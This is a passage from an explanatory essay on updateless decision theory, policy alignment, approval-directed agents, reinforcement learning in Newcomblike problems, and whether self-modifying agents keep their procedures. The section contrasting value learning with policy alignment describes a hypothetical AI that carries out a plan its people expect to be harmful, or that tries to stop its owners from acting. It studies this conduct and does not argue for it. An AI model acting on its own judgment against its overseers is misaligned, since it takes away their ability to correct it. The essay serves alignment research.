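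Demski also denied that anyone had shown a UDT agent would want to stay as it is. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched results giving conditions under which several versions of UDT would preserve themselves. One commenter had argued earlier that a person who programs an AI is probably correlated mostly with other people, while the superintelligence it becomes a thousand years later is correlated mostly with other superintelligences. The person might then not want the later machine to act on correlations that the person doesn't share. Demski agreed that ruling this out requires the large assumption that programming an act in advance has the same correlations as performing it.

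Another commenter on Soto's essay points out that an agent can be consistent without ever paying. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts its own later choices and makes only plans it will carry out. It knows it will refuse Omega, so it never plans to pay. Wei Dai replies that such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could do that before learning the result. Both are right, so requiring consistency supports paying only if consistency includes approving of one's own decision theory. For the digit, "before learning the result" means before doing enough arithmetic to know it.

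### Why no setting wins everywhere

All these rules determine how much an agent's actions may depend on what it learns. Soto argues that no such rule is best for every agent. Acting on new information helps an agent respond to its circumstances, but others who foresee the response can exploit it.

In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does, and swerves if necessary, never crashes but gives the other a reason to drive on. A driver who commits first may scare the other into swerving. With Alice's payoffs, a driver will prefer committing to swerving if they think the probability that the other has also committed is below 10%. If both drivers start with such a low estimate, both will commit and crash. Each has an incentive to commit before thinking about the other, a situation known as a *commitment race*.

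Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness has nothing to do with fearing information. An updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it never has to stay ignorant unless somebody is specifically punishing it for knowing things. Soto accepted this and said he had caricatured such agents for illustration. He has in mind the choice of whether to let an act *depend* on a piece of information, which an updateless agent has to make using a prior formed before it knew much about the other players.

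Another commenter wanted software that information can't harm, since in the worst case an agent can do what its ignorant self would have done. But the ignorant self may have been badly wrong. If an agent expects only one use for the digit, say a quiz question, it can compute the answer for the quiz and ignore it when dealing with Omega. As Soto notes, though, agents seldom know in advance where information will help or harm them. In a comment thread headed *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior*, he grants that a prior can take into account that it is missing a lot, but he thinks any prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to commit itself permanently.

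The same commenter also suggested that the drivers in Chicken could let a coin decide who swerves, and sometimes drive on to punish anyone who refuses to follow it. If both have Alice's payoffs, the coin is worth −0.5 to each of them. A bully who always drives on gets 0 if the other swerves and −10 if not, so a 5% chance of a crash makes bullying no better than the coin. Soto replied that this assumes the drivers agree on what is fair, and that an opponent with a different idea of fairness might punish the driver who enforces the coin toss.

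He grants that most deliberation is probably safe for agents in the actual world, and that rules fitted to that world may work very well. Demski expects some benefit from accepting Omega's offer a limited number of times, and replied that an agent can be updateless in some decisions and updateful in others. Soto agreed, but insisted that an agent has to be one or the other in any single decision.

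### Uncertainty about what to care about

Demski's latest proposal, *Geometric UDT* (2025), starts from a case in which an updateless agent ought to learn. Its designers don't know whether they ultimately value rainbows or puppies, and think each is equally likely. If they value rainbows, filling the universe with them is worth 100. If they value puppies, filling it with puppies is worth 90, because puppies are harder to make. The agent will quickly discover which one they value.

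If only the actual universe counts, making whichever the designers value has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of 50. The updateless machine therefore does what it learns its designers want. Ordinary learning works here because of the agreement result in the opening section.

But under each hypothesis, people's values might also apply to the other universe, so that people who value puppies also want puppies in the universe where people value rainbows. Demski calls such hypotheses *nosy neighbours*.

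| Policy | Value if puppies matter | Value if rainbows matter | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 180 | 0 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Make whichever is valued | 90 | 100 | 95 |

An updateless machine now always makes rainbows, even after learning that its designers care only about puppies.

Geometric UDT treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. Without an agreement, the machine does what an updateful agent would do, which here gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the *product* of their gains over this fallback, an idea from the mathematician John Nash. Always making rainbows is ruled out because it would lower the puppy hypothesis's payoff by 90. No policy in this example improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, so the machine makes puppies or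 rainbows, whichever is valued.

The result also fits expected utility with a different prior. With weights of 10/19 on puppies and 9/19 on rainbows, all the policies in the table tie at about 94.7. Demski calls a prior that supports the bargain "fair" and the prior that represents the designers' actual beliefs "honest".

A critic in the comments thought the machine should just make rainbows, because they are easier to make and, if both hypotheses care equally about both universes, it doesn't matter which universe is actual. Demski agrees if the 50% expresses how much the designers care about each. If it expresses their uncertainty about what they truly value, he says, Geometric UDT is better by their true values, whatever those are. His table doesn't support this, because if they truly value rainbows, always making rainbows gives them 200 and the bargain gives them only 100. The bargain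 does guarantee that neither hypothesis does worse than it would with an updateful machine.

The method also has technical problems. If two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences, one can gain only if the other loses, so the product can't rise above zero and the machine has no reason to prefer even an improvement for all the other hypotheses. A commenter noted that two losses also multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that leave any hypothesis worse off than the fallback.

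Demski had tried out the idea of bargaining on repeated mugging before he had this rule. Suppose Omega will come five times and the agent starts with $500. Treat "the digit is even" and "the digit is odd" as the two parties, and maximise the product of their final wealth. Paying k times gives

($500 − $100k) × ($500 + $10,000k).

The product is about 4.2 million for one payment, 6.15 million for two and 6.1 million for three, so the agent pays twice and then stops. This calculation assumes that both parties get nothing if they fail to agree. Geometric UDT's fallback is instead to refuse, which leaves each with $500. Every payment then makes the even party worse off without compensation, so the parties cannot strike a bargain and the agent never pays.

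If the digit's parity is instead ordinary uncertainty within a single party, the agent maximises expected utility under the honest prior and always pays. Its choice in the bet on pi then depends on whether it regards the digit as an unknown fact or as part of what it cares about. An agent that cares only about what happens given actual mathematics would refuse. This is the earlier objection about caring only for one's own world, which is more convincing here because there is no other world to neglect.

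### Which designer?

"What the designer would have preferred" needs no further explanation in ordinary problems such as the umbrella case. Suppose two designers start from the same prior, but only one has already learned something that the agent will also learn. By the agreement result, both give the same instructions for every situation that can still arise given that information.

In Omega's bet on the digit of pi, a designer who hasn't computed the digit wants the agent to pay, while a designer who has computed it wants the agent to refuse. The two designers may have the same values, decision theory and observations of the world, so we can't state what a designer prefers without specifying how much arithmetic they have done.

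When an agent has an actual designer, one could use whatever that person believed on finishing the code. This gives a definite answer if the designer had a view about the digit, but it makes the rational act depend on whether a calculation ended just before or just after that moment. In theories such as Meacham's and FDT, the rational act depends on what the agent *would* have bound itself to do, so there is no actual date to use. Anyone applying these theories has to stipulate how much the imagined earlier self knows, and "maximise expected utility" does not determine that.

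## An AI whose beliefs differ from those of the people it serves

The designer who had not computed the digit of pi could have done the agent's arithmetic with enough time. People who build an AI to act for them may find it harder to reach its conclusions themselves, because it may have read more than they have, calculated further or started from other assumptions. They have to decide beforehand whether it should act on their beliefs or its own.

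Demski's essay *Policy Alignment* compares two answers. For simplicity, it assumes that the people have consistent probabilities P_H and utilities U_H, and that the AI knows U_H exactly.

*Value learning*: the AI takes the act with the highest expectation of U_H according to its own probabilities.

Under *policy alignment*, the AI takes the act with the highest expected U_H according to P_H. If e is everything the AI knows when it acts, it picks the act a that maximises E_H[U_H | the AI does a when it knows e].

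The condition in the last formula describes a rule for situation e, so the people can evaluate it without knowing that e has occurred. Policy alignment uses the people's beliefs the way UDT uses the prior.

The two rules differ in some familiar cases. Suppose an AI has the first million digits of pi in memory and its owners know no more than a hundred. A value learner refuses Omega's bet on a digit even though its owners would want it to accept, and it may try to stop them from accepting such a bet themselves. A very broad prior causes the opposite problem, as it did with Lizard World. Predictors in a world to which this prior assigns a higher probability than ours might offer to promote U_H there if the AI promotes alien values here. The AI could find that bargain attractive, though its owners would not.

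In the most practically important case, which involves no predictor, an AI expects its plan to do a great deal of good, the people it serves expect the plan to do harm, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner carries out the plan, while a policy-aligned AI does not. Demski hopes that policy alignment would make an AI easier to correct, because the AI could be confident in its plan and still conclude that people would want it to defer to them. He admits that the AI is not guaranteed to reach this conclusion, and that a value learner might avoid such situations because it would know that people like to be consulted about big decisions.

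### Separating beliefs from values

Value learning requires inferring people's utilities separately from their probabilities. Demski doubts that the two can be separated, because many different pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices.

Suppose a patient can have either a treatment that will cure her or do nothing, or an alternative that is certain to help a little. Count a cure as 1 and no improvement as 0. Ann gives the treatment an 80% chance of working and values the alternative at 0.5. Ben gives the treatment a 50% chance and values the alternative at 0.2. Both choose the treatment. Ann's odds on a cure are 4 to 1, and she chooses the treatment if they are better than 1 to 1. Ben's odds are 1 to 1, and he chooses it if they are better than 1 to 4. If they agree on how reliable a test is, its result multiplies both their odds by the same factor. Ben's odds therefore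 stay a quarter of Ann's, and because his threshold is also a quarter of hers, they make the same choice whatever the result.

Demski calls such a change *Jeffrey-Bolker rotation*, after Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, who discovered the ambiguity. For each world w, it replaces the probability P(w) and the utility U(w) with

P′(w) = P(w) × (cU(w) + d) and U′(w) = (aU(w) + b) / (cU(w) + d).

The constants must keep the new probabilities positive and summing to 1, and ad must be greater than bc. An option that had expected utility V now has expected utility (aV + b)/(cV + d), which rises with V. The ranking of the options therefore stays the same, although both the probabilities and the utilities have changed.

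An observer might try to tell Ann from Ben by offering a coin toss between a cure and nothing in place of the alternative. Ann is indifferent. Ben prefers the toss if he gives heads a probability of 1/2, but the rotation applies to the coin too. If he gives heads a probability of only 1/5 when it brings a cure, he is also indifferent. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard method of measuring utilities avoids this problem by taking the probabilities in such lotteries as given. This is a modest assumption about real people, most of whom give heads a probability of 1/2, so the ambiguity is probably smaller in practice than in theory. Demski reports that Stuart Armstrong, who has studied how hard it is to infer human values, is hopeful for a similar reason, namely that we already know a lot about people.

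A critic in the comments on *Policy Alignment* suggests that we can distinguish probabilities from ideal utilities because only probabilities change with new information. But Ann and Ben both update their probabilities and keep their utilities fixed, so we can't use this test to tell which description of their shared behaviour is right.

The ambiguity matters once an AI combines people's utilities with its own beliefs. Suppose the AI gives the treatment a 30% chance of producing a cure. Ann's utilities then favour the alternative and Ben's favour the treatment, but the AI could not tell from any choice either of them makes which one it is working for. A policy-aligned AI needs only their ranking of its acts, which the rotation leaves unchanged.

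### When people want the AI to use what it has learned

Under policy alignment, the AI can still use information that people don't have, as the treatment example shows. Suppose the people share Ann's figures, and the AI can run a test that is right 95% of the time, whether or not the treatment would work. If the result is negative, the AI's probability of a cure falls to 0.04/0.23, or about 17%, so the alternative now looks better to it. People who have not heard the result still think the treatment has an 80% chance of working.

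They can, however, compare the AI's possible policies by their own prior.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always treat | 0.8 |
| Always give the alternative | 0.5 |
| Treat unless the test is negative | 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.5 = 0.875 |
| Treat only if the test is negative | 0.04 + 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.425 |

The people want the AI to act on its updated belief, even when that conflicts with the probability they hold at that moment. The agreement result from the opening section applies because nothing in this case responds to the AI's policy as a whole.

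Suppose the people think the test is right with probability r, while the AI still puts its accuracy at 95%. To them, treating unless the test is negative is worth 0.4 + 0.5r, which beats the 0.8 from always treating only if r is above 80%. If they put the accuracy at 70%, the policy is worth 0.75, and they would still think the treatment had a 63% chance of working after a negative result. A value learner would respond to that result by giving the alternative, while a policy-aligned AI would give the treatment. The AI and the people have both updated correctly on the same result, so to agree they would need evidence about the test itself, such as its past record.

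An AI might also start from a different prior. People can then treat its probability as one more test reading. They can ask how often the treatment cures patients for whom this AI reports, say, 17%. If they think it cures fewer than half of them, they want the AI to give the alternative, however it arrived at the number. So if people and the AI share values and nothing else depends on the AI's policy, they really conflict only where they disagree about how far to trust the AI's evidence and reasoning.

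The commenter who proposed the test for probabilities also objects that an AI that has worked out the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if it can't explain why and its owner would disapprove. Demski replies that an owner who thinks the AI is well calibrated about lotteries would approve of the policy of buying, while one who thinks it isn't has no reason to want the ticket. But an owner needs very little trust to approve of buying a $2 ticket for a $1 million prize. An owner who expects the AI to be right once in 1,000 such claims values the ticket at $1,000. The owner would need far more trust to approve of a plan that would do great harm if the AI were wrong.

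### Human error in the prior

An AI that always defers to people's beliefs could make their mistakes permanent. Wei Dai wrote in the comments that he was very confused about what his own prior should be, and might change it if someone solved various philosophical problems for him. Perhaps an AI should not adopt any of that prior uncritically. If probabilities measure something objective, such as how real each possible world is, Dai would want the AI to find the correct prior. If they only measure how much he cares about each world, he might want it to use his own prior.

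Demski replies that someone who knows they are confused expects good arguments to change their mind. So that person's own beliefs imply that the AI should look for such arguments and act on them. The AI can also run any algorithm that people trust more than their own judgment and use its output. For example, a manager who trusts a planning program would want its solution to a scheduling problem, even though she could never have found it herself.

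This answers only part of the objection, because people can trust the wrong program, and the AI has no reason to act on a good argument if they would reject it. Demski says he accepts policy alignment only as far as he accepts UDT. He doesn't fully accept UDT because he doesn't know which state of a reasoner's beliefs would deserve to be fixed forever.

Another commenter doubts that a policy-aligned AI would tell the manager the answer. By the manager's present beliefs, almost any particular schedule is wrong, so recommending it scores badly. But the rule being evaluated is to recommend a schedule *when the program has returned it*, and a manager who trusts the program thinks the schedule is probably right in that case. This reply fails if the AI's evidence includes things people can't understand, because they have no opinion about how the AI should respond to them. Demski suggests ranking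 short descriptions of policies instead, but notes that people may not understand a short program either.

The AI also has to estimate what people believe, and it can get this wrong. One commenter would therefore build an AI that uses its own beliefs but asks for clarification when its choice differs too much from what people would approve of. That seems sensible when there is time to ask.

### An overseer's decision theory and the agent's

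People can disagree with an AI about how to choose as well as about what is true. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. After each act, the overseer scores it by estimating how much utility it achieved. The agent is a model of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act in ways that earn rewards.

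The overseer and the agent can each follow either EDT or CDT. The overseer can estimate utility given that the agent did a (EDT) or given an outside intervention that makes the agent do a (CDT). The agent can look for the act that is the best evidence of a high score (EDT) or for the act that would cause one (CDT).

Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with an opaque box and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. If the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent has made, the agent's act adds no information about utility, and both ways of scoring give the same number. The agent then in effect pursues the money by its own decision theory, as it would without an overseer.

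Suppose instead that the money goes into an investment that the overseer never sees, so the score depends only on the act. An EDT overseer scores taking one box at 900,000 and taking both at 101,000. Even a CDT agent takes one box in this case, because its act causes the score, though it doesn't cause the money to be in the large box. A CDT overseer scores taking both boxes 1,000 higher than taking one, whatever she thinks the large box holds, so even an EDT agent takes both.

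| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | Takes both | Takes both |
| CDT | EDT | Takes both | Takes one |
| EDT | CDT | Takes one | Takes both |
| EDT | EDT | Takes one | Takes one |

Oesterheld proves that an agent's behaviour follows the overseer's decision theory when the score depends only on the act, and the agent's own theory when the score depends on the results. The proof leaves open the cases in between, where the overseer considers both.

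A CDT overseer who sees only the act agrees that an agent that has taken both boxes has probably earned only $1,000, so she considers the EDT score the more accurate estimate of what the agent achieved. But if she gives that score, the agent will take one box, which she thinks is a mistake. To prevent that, she would have to give a score she believes is inaccurate.

A designer who wants the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer assign scores before observing anything new about the world. Oesterheld warns that such scores are less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the act and the world, the designer needs to get both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories right.

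Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows, so the two never disagree about the facts. Without this assumption, early scoring can also lead the agent to ignore evidence that the overseer lacks. In the treatment example, an overseer who hasn't seen the test result scores treating at 0.8 and the alternative at 0.5, so the agent treats everyone. An overseer who waits to see which patients recover rewards the agent for using the test. Under early scoring, the agent can follow the overseer's decision theory and still use its own evidence only if the overseer sees that evidence too or scores the whole policy.

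### What training selects

Oesterheld's agent already understands its situation, whereas a system that learns by trial and error has to find out what works. Its designers choose the learning rule rather than the policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines which policies such a system can settle on when its environment responds to the policy itself.

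Their opening example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so careful days bring fewer accidents and only slightly longer trips, and the car learns to be careful. But once many such cars are on the road, people learn that they rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Careful driving then takes much longer than the trial suggested and loses some of its safety benefit.

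The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state s′ and the reward depend on the current state s and the act a. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, they can also depend directly on the policy π, which gives the probability of each act in each state. The next state is then a function T(s, a, π), and the reward is a function R(s, a, s′, π).

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners. Such a learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking act a in state s, corrects it as rewards come in, and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the large box holds 10 if it is full and the small box holds 5. The agent takes only the large box with probability p, and the predictor fills that box with the same probability. Taking one box then pays 10p on average, and taking both pays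 10p + 5. The policy as a whole is worth

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always take one box, which is worth 10. But a learner following this policy gets 15 when it occasionally tries taking both boxes, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often. The learner's value estimates for both choices fall, but its estimate for taking both stays 5 higher. The learner can settle only on always taking both, which is worth 5.

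The general theorem applies to learners that become greedy, meaning that their probability of taking an act with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. Any policy such a learner settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that each act it takes is the best one given that the agent follows that policy. The absent-minded driver's best plan passed a similar test because his credences counted every point at which he chose. The learner's estimate of an act's value includes what follows the act, but not the policy's effect on the predictor. Its designers can therefore reward it for exactly what they value and still not get the ex ante optimal policy.

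The loss can be much larger than in Newcomb's problem. In another example, an agent takes act A with probability p and otherwise takes act B. A is worth 1 − 100(p − ½)², and B is worth 1 less. The best policy takes A with probability 0.505 and is worth about 0.5. Since A is always better than B, the only ratifiable policy is to always take A, which is worth −24.

If the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way she fails to foresee, the opaque-box problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. A learning agent then finds that it gets more money by taking one box, and learns to do so. With transparent boxes, it separately estimates what each act pays when the large box is full. Taking both then pays $1,000 more, so by the theorem the agent can't settle on leaving the small box, even though its designer would want it to.

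A learner that stops exploring may do better. The theorem then requires only that the acts the agent still takes be equally good. An agent that always takes one box meets this condition because it no longer checks what it would get from taking both. An agent that always takes both meets it too, so the learner would reach the right policy only by luck.

A learner may also never settle on a policy, even though every Newcomblike process has a ratifiable one if rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy. In *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to the city where he expects to find the agent, so the best policy is to toss a fair coin between Damascus and Aleppo. A learner that always takes the act with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, cannot give the two cities equal probability, so it never settles.

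Softmax learners give acts with similar estimated values similar probabilities. In one simulated version of Death in Damascus, the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and these learners reliably found it if they became greedy slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three acts where learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy whenever the agent gets close. They prove that a broad class of learners almost surely never settles on that policy.

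They suspect the same happens in rock-paper-scissors when a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10, and the opponent plays each move as often as the agent does. Their simulated agents kept switching between moves, but they haven't proved that this goes on forever. Always playing rock would guarantee a draw and a payoff of 0, because the opponent would always play rock too. Mixing the three moves equally, which is ratifiable, loses an average of 3 per game.

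One remedy is to have the learner estimate the value of whole policies instead of single acts. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite shows that such learners come to choose the best of the policies they consider. Bell and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem in principle, but say it is not yet clear how practical the remedy is. The more recent *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also discusses Newcomb's problem. It holds that CDT and EDT both misrepresent the environment's causal structure, and studies learners designed to do well in the worst case.

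### Keeping the procedure when the agent can rewrite it

Even if the designers install the procedure they want, an agent that can rewrite itself might replace it, as a CDT agent would by turning itself into son-of-CDT. Demski and colleagues ask when an agent would keep its procedure. In their terms, an agent *trusts* its later self, or another agent, if it would not prefer to modify that self or agent given the chance. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them has no incentive to change them over time.

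UDT1.1 chooses a complete policy at once. The proof that it never gains by rewriting itself assumes, like the builder's argument for paying Omega, that payoffs depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. For every policy in which the agent rewrites itself, there is then another in which it behaves the same way from the start and at most pretends to rewrite itself. The two policies therefore have the same payoff.

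Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already chosen all its future acts doesn't need to trust anyone. Real agents have to do new thinking when a situation arises, and can't foresee all their conclusions. UDT1 is closer to this, since it chooses its response to each observation separately. It too never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, but only under stronger assumptions:

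- Rewriting changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and can't make the agent rewrite itself again.
- Rewriting a response is worth exactly as much as giving the new response without having rewritten anything.
- The agent knows that it will choose by UDT1, though it need not know what it will choose.
- The agent expects its separate choices to fit together. An agent that expected to ask for $10 after both results of the coin toss, when it could have had $20, would have a reason to rewrite itself.
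- The agent expects its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best option available then.

The last assumption is the most demanding. The agent must be like a chess player who knows exactly how strong her next move will be before she knows which move it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own probabilities, and there is no known practical method for doing this in full.

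In all these results, the earlier and later selves rank acts by the same prior. The agent can still use evidence, as a variant of counterfactual mugging shows. Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. Omega then tosses the coin again, asks the agent for $10 if it lands heads, and may pay the agent $100 if it lands tails. Suppose 20 practice tosses have all landed heads, so the chance that the next toss lands heads is 21/22.

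If Omega's payment depends on what the agent would do after seeing those 20 heads, paying has an expected value of 1/22 × $100 − 21/22 × $10 = −$5. A UDT agent therefore refuses, as an updateful agent would. Suppose Omega instead pays with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice results the agent could have seen. A policy of paying after 20 heads then gains ½ × $100 − 21/22 × $10, or about $40, so the UDT agent pays. Both figures should be multiplied by the chance of seeing 20 heads, but this doesn't change their signs. The UDT agent acts on the practice tosses when Omega's prediction takes them into account, and otherwise pays regardless of the results.

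Demski and colleagues also want to know when people can trust an AI, but people don't share the AI's prior, whereas its earlier self does. Someone who thinks the medical test is 70% accurate will want to modify an AI that puts its accuracy at 95%, even if the AI meets every condition of the theorem. An agent that preserves its procedure also preserves any mistakes in its prior, so its stability is reassuring only to people who approve of that prior. The theorems also don't show that the AI would let people correct it. Demski and colleagues treat accepting correction as another kind of trust, in which the AI doesn't want to interfere with people's decisions.

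Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Understanding Trust Project Update*, Demski's note of January 2026, describes a follow-up paper in which any act might disrupt the agent's computation, rather than only a special class of acts that are certain to rewrite it. An unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims that a learning agent does not need perfect knowledge of its later choice's value, because its errors vanish on average. But an earlier post, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, points out that its argument for self-trust fails if the agent sometimes explores, because the agent then does not always take the act it considers best. Value-based learners usually need to explore to get accurate estimates.

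Demski's essay *Coherent Care* adds that relying on a fixed prior seems to work especially badly when people and AI use different concepts, because a prior stated in one set of concepts may not cover possibilities described in the other. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, his current project starts from agents that do update their beliefs. He uses one logical inductor to represent the progress of human science and philosophy and another to represent that of AI, and studies when one should trust the other.
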